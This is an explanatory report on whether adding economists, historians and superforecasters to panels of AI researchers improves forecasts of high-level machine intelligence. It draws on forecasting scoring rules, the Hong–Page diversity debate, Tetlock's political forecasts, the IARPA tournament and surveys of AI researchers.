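# Does broadening the expert base improve forecasts of advanced AI?

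## What a broader expert base is, and how pooling can reduce error

Forecasts of advanced AI are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely they are to do so by a given year. A common target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No accepted theory predicts when that will happen, so researchers collect judgements by surveying AI scientists, convening panels, running forecasting tournaments and reading prediction market prices.

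Forecasts of advanced AI vary with who makes them and how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, places the central estimates of prediction markets and of models built on computing trends in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers available for the review gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Differing definitions explain some of that gap, but the review also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

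The expert base of a forecast is the set of people whose judgements it uses. It may include domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Aggregation combines their separate answers into one forecast, for example by taking a mean.

### Enlarging a panel and broadening it

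Adding 900 machine-learning researchers to a panel of 100 enlarges the expert base, while adding economists, historians of technology and superforecasters broadens it. The two are easy to confuse because both add people. A survey of several thousand AI researchers is larger but narrower than a panel of forty people from four professions, and size alone doesn't show which of the two will forecast better.

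In many subjects, a track record shows which forecasters to trust. A meteorologist, for example, issues hundreds of rain forecasts a year that anyone can check. Nobody has a track record of forecasting HLMI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". An organiser therefore has to pick members by profession, or by their record on other questions, and hope that skill at forecasting elections or test scores carries over to an event that may be decades away.

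Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems, who could expose blind spots and challenge shared assumptions. Their reasoning implies a conjecture that these newcomers will make different errors from the people already on the panel. Simple arithmetic shows how much the benefit of adding them depends on whether they do.

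### Grading a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme, or ranges narrower, than the outcomes justify.

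The Brier score and the log score each compress a set of probabilities and outcomes into one number. For a yes/no question the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The log score, in the form used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is better for both. (Some tournaments add up the Brier score over the yes and the no, which doubles every figure.)

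In an invented example, three people forecast the chance of yes on ten questions, five of which end in yes. Ada says 50% every time. Ben says 80% on five questions, four of which end in yes, and 20% on the other five, one of which does. Cleo says 99% where Ben says 80%, and 1% where Ben says 20%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.69 |
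| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 99% on five, 1% on five | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Ada and Ben are both calibrated, but only Ben discriminates. Cleo discriminates exactly as well as Ben but is badly overconfident. She still beats Ada on the Brier score, but does much worse than Ada on the log score, which penalizes near-certain forecasts very heavily when they turn out wrong. The ranking of forecasters can therefore depend on the scoring rule, which matters when one group tends to state more extreme probabilities than another.

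Under both the Brier and log scores, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The derivative in q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, so reporting a probability above or below p makes the expected score worse.

This kind of grading needs many outcomes. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, the outcome alone would not show whether 30% was the right number.

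### Averages, spread and bracketing

For a forecast of a date or a quantity, the usual measure is the squared error. Write t for the true value, x₁ to xₙ for the forecasts and m for their mean. Each forecaster's error splits in two:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over the panel. The cross term drops out, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and rearranging what is left gives

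(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the group's mean forecast equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of forecasts, whether or not the forecasters are competent or independent of one another.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one forecaster predicts HLMI in 2030, another predicts 2050, and it arrives in 2036. They miss by 6 and 14 years, so their average squared error is (36 + 196)/2 = 116. Each forecast lies 10 years from the mean of 2040, so the spread is 10² = 100. The mean misses by 4 years, so its squared error is 16, which equals the average squared error minus the spread (116 − 100).

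Since the spread is never negative, the mean's squared error cannot exceed the average squared error of the panel's members, but it can easily exceed that of the best member. If HLMI arrived in 2032, the forecaster who said 2030 would have missed by two years and the mean by eight. The case for averaging is strongest when nobody can tell in advance who the best member is, and AI timelines are an extreme example.

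How much averaging helps depends on where the forecasts lie relative to the truth. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on different sides of it. It follows from the identity that two forecasts bracket the truth exactly when averaging them removes more than half of their average squared error. In the example, averaging removes 100 of 116. If HLMI arrived in 2060 instead, both forecasts would be too early, by 30 and 10 years, and averaging would remove the same 100 from an average squared error of 500, or only a fifth.

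Measured in plain years, averaging the forecasts helps if advanced AI arrives in 2036, because the forecasters miss by 10 years on average and their mean misses by 4. It doesn't help if advanced AI arrives in 2060, because both misses are 20 years. Larrick and Soll found in their experiments that people commonly believe, wrongly, that averaging two judges' estimates does no better than the average judge. It does better whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value.

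The Brier score is also a squared error, so the identity applies to averaged probabilities. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 20% and 60% and it happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36, and the difference of 0.04 is the spread. Two probabilities can't bracket the outcome of a single yes/no question, because the outcome is always at one end of the scale, so the improvement comes entirely from squaring, which penalises large misses disproportionately.

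Adding disagreement can make a pooled forecast less accurate. If a third forecaster who says 2100 joins the pair above, and arrival is still in 2036, the spread rises from 100 to 867. But the average individual squared error rises more, from 116 to 1,443, so the squared error of the mean rises from 16 to 576. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the identity, which is also called the Diversity Prediction Theorem. The example supports this, since it shows that one can't raise the spread and assume the average individual error will stay the same.

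### Errors that the whole panel shares

Yaniv and colleagues (2012) describe a subjective estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error, and a constant bias, meaning a steady tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging people's estimates shrinks the random errors but not a bias that everyone shares.

A panel can also share its luck. Forecasters who read the same papers and watched the same demonstrations will tend to be too optimistic together or too pessimistic together, even if neither direction is typical of them over the long run. To put this into the arithmetic, let each forecast miss by b + uᵢ, where b is the shared bias and uᵢ is a chance part with mean zero and variance s². Let r be the correlation between the chance parts of any two members. The variance of the averaged chance parts is

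(1/n²)[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

and so the expected squared error of the panel's mean is

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Inviting more people of the same kind shrinks only the term containing n and leaves b² + rs² unchanged.

The following numbers are invented to show the sizes involved. Let b be 5 years (the panel leans late), s be 20 years and r be 0.3. One forecaster alone has an expected squared error of 425, equivalent to a miss of about 21 years. A panel of 10 reduces it to about 173, a panel of 100 to 148, and a panel of 1,000 to 145, which is the floor to the nearest whole number. The first ten people account for nearly all of the reduction. Expanding the panel from 100 to 1,000 reduces the typical miss only from 12.2 years to 12.1.

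From inside the panel, the organiser can see only the disagreement among its members, which in a large panel has a variance of (1 − r)s² = 280, or a standard deviation of about 17 years. Subtracting 280 from 425 leaves 145, as the identity requires. But the disagreement would be exactly the same in a panel with a bias of 25 years. The wide differences among similar people that Sarma and colleagues describe are therefore not evidence that the group is free of shared bias, and close agreement would not be evidence of accuracy either.

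Suppose the organiser now broadens the panel by adding an equally large group from another profession. The newcomers' forecasts vary as much as the researchers' do, and have a correlation of 0.3 with one another but only 0.1 with the researchers'. When both groups are large, the mean of each has a variance of 120 and the two means have a covariance of 40. The variance of the pooled mean is (120 + 120 + 2 × 40)/4 = 80. The pooled bias is halfway between the two groups' biases.

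If the newcomers lean 5 years early (a bias of −5), the biases cancel and the expected squared error falls from 145 to 80. Recruiting more colleagues, however many, would reduce the researchers' error by far less. If the newcomers lean 15 years late, the pooled bias is 10 and the error rises to 100 + 80 = 180. That is still lower than the average of the two groups' separate errors (145 for the researchers and 345 for the newcomers), but the researchers would have done better alone.

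The newcomers can be useful without erring in the opposite direction. With the same bias of +5 as the researchers, they would still cut the error to 105, because their random errors differ from the researchers'. On these numbers, they help as long as their bias is between about −21 and +11 years. But their forecasts need some independence from the researchers'. If the two groups' forecasts correlated at 0.3, as the researchers' do with each other, and had the same bias, the error would stay at 145. Adding an economist who takes all her views on AI from the researchers' own newsletters is therefore like adding another researcher.

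Giving a badly biased group less weight could reduce the error it adds to the pooled forecast, but estimating its bias requires known outcomes. There are none for HLMI, so the evidence has to come from questions that have resolved.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Advocates of diverse groups often rely on a stronger claim, that diversity can matter more than ability. The main source for this claim is Hong and Page (2004), whose paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* models search rather than averaging. *The Logic of Diversity* points out that each agent in the model starts where the previous one got stuck, so the guesses depend strongly on one another.

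Hong and Page's theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, where exactly one solution is best. An agent is a rule that takes a starting solution and returns one at least as good. Hong and Page assume that no agent finds the best solution from every starting point, that every solution except the best has at least one agent that moves away from it, and that a single agent has the highest average performance. A group stops only at a solution that none of its members moves away from. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ agents drawn at random jointly outperform the N₁ individually best agents out of N drawn at random.

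The proof has two steps. First, for any solution short of the best, a large enough random group will contain someone who can improve on it, so the group reaches the best solution. Second, in a very large draw, the single best agent appears so often that the top N₁ agents are all copies of it. The copies get stuck at the same solutions, so a group of them does no better than one.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step sizes between 1 and 12. It tried them in turn, moved whenever a step reached a higher value, and stopped when none did. Over 50 trials, ten randomly chosen agents working in sequence reached an average value of 94.53, while the ten best agents reached 92.56. When steps could be as large as 20, the gap widened, with averages of 96.08 and 93.52. The best agents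 tended to use the same few step sizes. With groups of twenty, the gap shrank to about one point because the group of best agents was more varied.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both halves of the paper. She showed that the theorem was false as stated, because agents can move back and forth between two solutions of equal value without improving. Requiring all values to differ fixes this, but she considered the repaired theorem trivial. In her illustration, each throw of a die picks one of six agents. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group containing all six. Ten thousand throws will produce so many copies of the best agent that the "best fifty" are all the same agent. The random group does better because it contains the best agent and the five others. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to an employer, who can't hire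 copies of the same applicant.

Thompson raised a separate objection to the simulation. She argued that if diversity explained the random group's success, a group with the highest possible diversity should do even better. But groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the random group's success to randomness, which computer scientists have long known to improve algorithms.

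The replies defend the simulation more successfully than the theorem. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though he finds value in the point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity, rather than randomness, as the explanation. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, note that Page had already added an assumption to deal with ties in his 2007 book. They reran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. They then built groups without randomness to cover as many different step sizes as possible, and these beat the random groups by a clear margin. The groups' success depended on their coverage of the available steps, which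 is a form of diversity. Hong and Page's measure does not capture this coverage because it compares two agents position by position, so it rates (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as wholly different even though they use the same steps.

The criticism that the theorem is trivial has held up well. Hong and Page themselves said that the group of identical best agents is an artefact of the finite version, and that in a more general version the best agents are only similar. But Romaniega derives the central conclusion, that everyone together always succeeds while the best agent alone sometimes fails, directly from the assumptions, without using identical agents or probability. He adds that the random group in the theorem always includes the best agent, and that under the same assumptions a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further on a problem than one.

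Grim and colleagues found a limit that is more relevant to experts. On a random landscape, an agent's success doesn't predict its success on the next one, so the "best" agents are only the luckiest. When the researchers smoothed the landscape, so that neighbouring points had similar values, skill began to carry over from one problem to another. Above a fairly low level of smoothness, groups of top performers outperformed random groups by a small but consistent margin (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Random groups did better again when agents had more step sizes to choose from, or when all members searched at once instead of in turn. Groups that mixed top performers with random agents beat both other kinds of group in many respects. However, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude from their own replication that the models give no reliable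 evidence of when diversity beats ability.

A panel that dates HLMI also differs from the agents in these models, who can tell at once whether a new solution is better than the old one and all agree on the answer. A forecaster who persuades the panel to move its date from 2040 to 2035 cannot find out whether the new date is better. Dating HLMI is more like estimating an unknown quantity. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study that reviews earlier research, reports that diversity has mattered more than individual ability in such estimates, while ability has tended to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems.

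## Political specialists and intelligence analysts whose forecasts were scored

Researchers have compared tens of thousands of expert forecasts about world politics with what happened. The best-known set comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began asking political specialists for probabilities in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

### Tetlock's political experts

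Tetlock asked 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism to predict events inside and outside their own fields. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions to analyse, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Questions typically offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying much the same. Someone who knew nothing could assign each outcome a one-third probability, and this baseline is the source of the dart-throwing chimpanzee in popular accounts.

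Specialists had trouble outperforming people from other fields when forecasting their own subject. They also had trouble beating a rule that projects past frequencies forward when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) restate these findings in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and complain that reviewers often exaggerated them into the claim that experts were no better than chimpanzees, which the data did not show.

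According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, simple algorithms that predicted the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and statistical models fitted to past values outperformed the experts by a wide margin.

The people from other fields were experts too. While preparing their 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb found that the main comparison in Tetlock's book is between specialists with doctorates and people with doctorates in other subjects. Tetlock calls the second group "dilettantes", a word he defines only in the last appendix. Both groups were far more accurate than undergraduates. The book therefore supports widening a panel from specialists on one region to scholars of neighbouring subjects, with little loss of individual accuracy. It doesn't support filling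 the panel with people who know nothing about politics, and it doesn't compare specialists with superforecasters, because nobody had yet identified any.

Tetlock describes overconfidence as the main finding. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that experts who claim to be 80% or 90% confident are often right only 60% or 70% of the time. Overconfidence of this size can give an expert who knows something useful about a subject a worse Brier score than someone who answers 50% to every question. On yes/no questions, an expert who always says 85% and is right 65% of the time scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The same expert would score 0.23 by saying 65%.

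Collins adds that knowledge of a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Recruiting more specialised experts may therefore make the forecast probabilities more extreme without making them much more accurate.

The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they changed their minds more readily. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have revised their beliefs after a surprise, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes made about 59% of that revision and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

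Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs among both specialists and dilettantes. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, hedgehogs' long-range forecasts were especially weak in their own field. Even the most fox-like experts were much less accurate than the statistical models.

Profession is therefore a crude guide to which experts to add. A panel of economists and historians could consist entirely of hedgehogs. But hedgehogs aren't necessarily bad for a pooled forecast, as long as they rely on different big ideas.

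### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most of Tetlock's questions resolved within five years. In 1988 and 1997, he also ran a small side project with questions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, which he and his colleagues could finally grade in 2022. Forecasters predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which national borders would move, both subjects that change slowly. Participants counted as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and considered the topic central to their professional identity.

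The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage at the start. So the value of specialists varied by subject within world politics, even when the same researchers used the same definition of expertise.

The result is fragile. Tetlock and colleagues list several weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for forecasters to deliberate. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew, but it disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had occurred. With so few large events to score, a different outcome in one near miss could change which group looks better.

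Tetlock and colleagues also discuss an error that has little to do with profession. If an event has a constant and independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century. Someone who averages the years would say 1% for the century, and someone who adds them would say 100%. Earlier research has repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. If specialists and newcomers both make this mistake, broadening the panel won't correct it.

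### Social scientists against the public

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a later test in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly values of up to 12 American measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. All teams received the same historical data, beginning in January 2017. In May 2020, 86 teams submitted forecasts for the following 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, submitted forecasts for the remaining six months.

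The organisers gave the same data and questions to 802 members of the public. They also built three naive forecasts: the historical average, a random walk (the last value plus random changes like those seen in the past), and a straight line fitted to part of the series.

In the first round, the scientists had significantly smaller errors than the public on four measures: life satisfaction, polarization, and explicit and implicit bias about gender and careers. They were no better on the other eight. The scientists beat all three naive forecasts on one measure in the first round and on five in the second. In the second round, their forecasts of polarization were much worse than the straight-line forecast.

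The forecasts covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many of the measures moved sharply before drifting back towards normal. Both the scientists and the public tended to start from the last few values they had seen and to expect too little change. The two groups' average predicted trends overlapped on half of the measures.

Adding a different kind of person here would have done little for the pooled forecast. The public lacked the scientists' training, but both groups saw the same graphs and relied on them in much the same way. The collaborative did not report how a mixture of the two groups would have scored. It compared scientists with the public using each participant's own error, so the comparison also can't show which group's average forecast would have been more accurate.

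Teams with a member who had published on the subject or had entered forecasting competitions before were more accurate, as were interdisciplinary teams. Teams that modelled the historical data beat the public, while teams that relied on theory or intuition did not. Simple statistical models beat complicated ones. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

But these effects were small. Apart from differences between the 12 measures, everything the researchers recorded about the teams and their methods explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Only model simplicity and experience in forecasting competitions had effects that the collaborative considered more than negligible. New data made a larger difference. Among teams that entered both rounds, the average error for the same six months fell by about a fifth once they could see how the pandemic had begun. Teams that joined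 only in November did as well as those revising an earlier forecast.

### The intelligence agencies' tournament

Tetlock's experts and the social scientists forecast mostly alone or in small teams they brought with them. The American intelligence agencies wanted to know whether better recruitment, training and arithmetic could produce better forecasts. Their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), investigated this from 2011 to 2015 through a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, a Good Authority article by some of the researchers, reports that IARPA chose five university and industry teams and gave them the same questions.

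The intelligence agencies chose more than 200 questions, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. Teams submitted probabilities every day while a question was open, and IARPA graded them on cumulative Brier scores, which rewarded teams for moving early towards the right answer.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers and had them give probabilities directly, a method called a prediction poll. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, put its advantage over the four other teams at 35% to 72%.

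The project tested several ways of improving forecasts and could separate some of their effects by assigning volunteers at random. One method was training volunteers to recognise common errors of judgement and to begin with base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year.

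Working in teams helped more. Tetlock and Gardner put the advantage of teams over people working alone at 23%. Team members could share information and challenge one another's reasoning, and in this tournament that benefit outweighed the risk that the same contact would lead them to make the same mistakes.

Each year the project selected the most accurate 2% of its volunteers as superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. They became more accurate the following year, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Part of that improvement may have come from their new teammates rather than from talent.

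The best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge than the other volunteers, who were already well above average on both. They were also more open-minded and spent longer thinking about their forecasts and revising them. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that a statistical model combining these traits and working conditions had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. The generalists were therefore not typical of the public, partly because they knew more about politics.

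Finally, the project combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. It then pushed the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, an adjustment known as extremizing.

How much each step contributes depends on which others are in place. Atanasov and colleagues found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that the advantage of elite crowds over less select ones was substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and prediction polls. ACE gives strong evidence for selecting people by their record but less evidence about selecting them by profession, since its success didn't depend on finding the right proportions of diplomats, economists and historians.

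### The claim about classified information

The project's most famous result is that amateurs using public information forecast better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. The claim became public on 1 November 2013, when the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. He attributed the finding to a participant in the project.

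The analysts' forecasts in this comparison come from a prediction market that the agencies ran on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a contract priced at 60% of its payout implied a probability of about 60%. They used points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

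In an unpublished 2015 paper, Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. This comparison, at least in its final form, can't be the original source of Ignatius's figure, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that he may have seen results from the previous year.

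More importantly, the paper did not compare superforecasters with analysts. The winning method, "all surveys logit", drew on all the project's poll forecasters, including thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin first described the result as a victory for superforecasters, as several publications had. They corrected their review after a reader challenged them, and the company confirmed that no pool in the paper consisted only of superforecasters.

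The two crowds had also pooled their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a market, where people who feel surer can place larger bets. The winning algorithm took the volunteers' most recent forecasts, weighted them by each person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues had tried many methods and picked the best afterwards, which tends to overstate its accuracy, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

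Leech and Yagudin therefore looked for a fairer comparison. The project had also run its own prediction market, whose traders were volunteers without access to secrets. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Institute for Progress (IFP), they report that this market had a 10% advantage over the analysts' market, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also note that a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

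| Method of pooling the volunteers' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Weighted and extremized polls | 34.7% better |

By a rough calculation, about 70% of the gap between the analysts' market and the winning algorithm was due to aggregation. The analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23 and the algorithm 0.15, a difference of 0.08. A volunteers' market that was 10% better than the analysts' would score about 0.207, so replacing analysts with volunteers accounts for about 0.023 of the difference. Replacing the market with the algorithm accounts for the other 0.057.

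Part of that 70% came from selecting forecasters, because the algorithm gave more weight to people with good records. Selection can also make a market perform well. The following year, the project gave superforecasters their own market, and it did about as well as the algorithm. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler treat this as indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts. The inference is reasonable, but it combines results from two different years, and the analysts were never selected and weighted in the same way. No one polled the analysts for probabilities and applied the same algorithm to their answers. Leech and Yagudin expect that doing so would have closed much of the gap.

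The scoring may have helped the volunteers as well. Goldstein and colleagues averaged the daily Brier scores over the life of each question. Suppose a question asks whether a leader will fall within 100 days. A forecast made on the first day counts for a tenth of the score if the leader falls on day ten, but only a hundredth if the leader stays in power throughout. A forecaster can therefore gain by exaggerating the chance of an early fall. This rule applied to the poll forecasters, but traders in both markets worked under a version of the log score that doesn't reward such exaggeration.

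It's also unclear how far the analysts' market represented expertise. Analysts specialise, but the questions covered the world, and someone who followed the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble. Participants chose to join, and David Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that this may have attracted analysts who enjoy making numerical forecasts and are better at it. They also received clear feedback, which analysts usually don't get on intelligence reports. If he is right, the volunteers equalled a group that forecast better than the typical analyst, though not necessarily one working in its own field.

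Comparing the market with ordinary intelligence reports is harder because the reports rarely contain numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked analysts to read reports and estimate the probabilities that the wording implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates. Mandel objected that the result depended heavily on the readers. Those who made more accurate forecasts themselves also drew more accurate probabilities from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers.

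The evidence therefore shows that an outside crowd with no access to classified material could roughly match an inside crowd in the same kind of market. It doesn't show that classified material is useless, or that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%. Possible explanations for the outsiders' performance include the gift cards worth $150 that the volunteers received for a year's work, and a tendency among people with access to secrets to trust them too much, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

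Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of experienced forecasters with a crowd of subject experts. It covered 217 questions on infectious disease, and the forecasters were about 3% better than the expert average. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues. Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise matters more in complex subjects such as machine learning, though with only 40% confidence.

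Goldstein and colleagues compared the two crowds but did not combine their forecasts, so ACE leaves open whether adding a few hundred analysts would have improved the volunteers' forecast. Pooling might have helped even if the analysts were no more accurate, since they had different information. The agencies had little interest in finding out. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why crowd forecasts hardly ever appeared in intelligence reports, and 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts who built their careers on regional knowledge have little reason to welcome a method that gives their rank no extra weight.

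### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

American intelligence agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes graded the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts from reports that Canadian analysts had written as part of their normal work.

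The results look very different from Tetlock's. The analysts' discrimination and calibration were both good. Where their probabilities were off, they were mainly underconfident, so likely events happened more often than they said and unlikely ones less often. Few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so they did not achieve these results by staying near the middle of the scale. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

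Both findings can be true because the same stated probability can be overconfident in one group and too cautious in another. For example, two groups might each say 80%, with the first right 60% of the time and the second 95%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern when questions vary in difficulty, and it occurs because people don't adjust their confidence enough for how hard a question is.

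The two groups also faced different questions. Tetlock wrote the questions for his experts, often about events several years away, and wanted an answer to each. Intelligence analysts choose many of the forecasts in their reports and can leave out matters on which the evidence favors no particular outcome. Those omissions would raise their share of correct forecasts even if they knew no more than Tetlock's experts.

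Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts, when difficulty alone would have made them less so. The analysts were also more underconfident about matters more important for policy, which fits the idea that people become cautious when they have to answer for their mistakes. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, whereas an analyst's forecast goes through superiors to a government that may act on it. An analyst attracts more criticism for giving 98% to something that doesn't happen than for giving 80% to something that does.

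The Canadian study shows that professional knowledge doesn't always lead to overconfidence. But it had no generalists answering the same questions, so it cannot establish that these analysts were better forecasters than the people in Tetlock's study or the volunteers in ACE.

Making forecasts more extreme improves those of a cautious group but worsens those of an overconfident one, which matters to anyone pooling forecasts from several professions. In the invented example, replacing the cautious group's 80% with 95% would lower its Brier score from 0.07 to about 0.05, but the same change would raise the overconfident group's score from 0.28 to 0.36. Mandel and Barnes found that recalibrating the real forecasts in this way removed much of the underconfidence, but they could do it only because they knew the outcomes.

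## Surveys confined to AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

Nobody can yet score forecasts of HLMI as Tetlock and IARPA scored forecasts about world politics. But surveys since 2012 have repeatedly asked AI researchers when they expect HLMI, and the largest sample was sixteen times the size of the earliest. Comparing the answers shows whether asking more AI researchers produces a steadier date, and whether they answer consistently.

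### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The philosophy group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about progress. The general intelligence group had attended two Oxford conferences for people who want AI research to return to building machines with general abilities. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living AI authors.

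Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
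| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median matches the general intelligence group's, although the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. The general intelligence group supplied 42% of the replies, and many people in the other groups probably also chose round years such as 2040. Averaging the four medians, which gives each group equal weight, yields 2047. So the headline date depended partly on which group replied most readily. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two most responsive groups attended, and they link the higher response rates to this.

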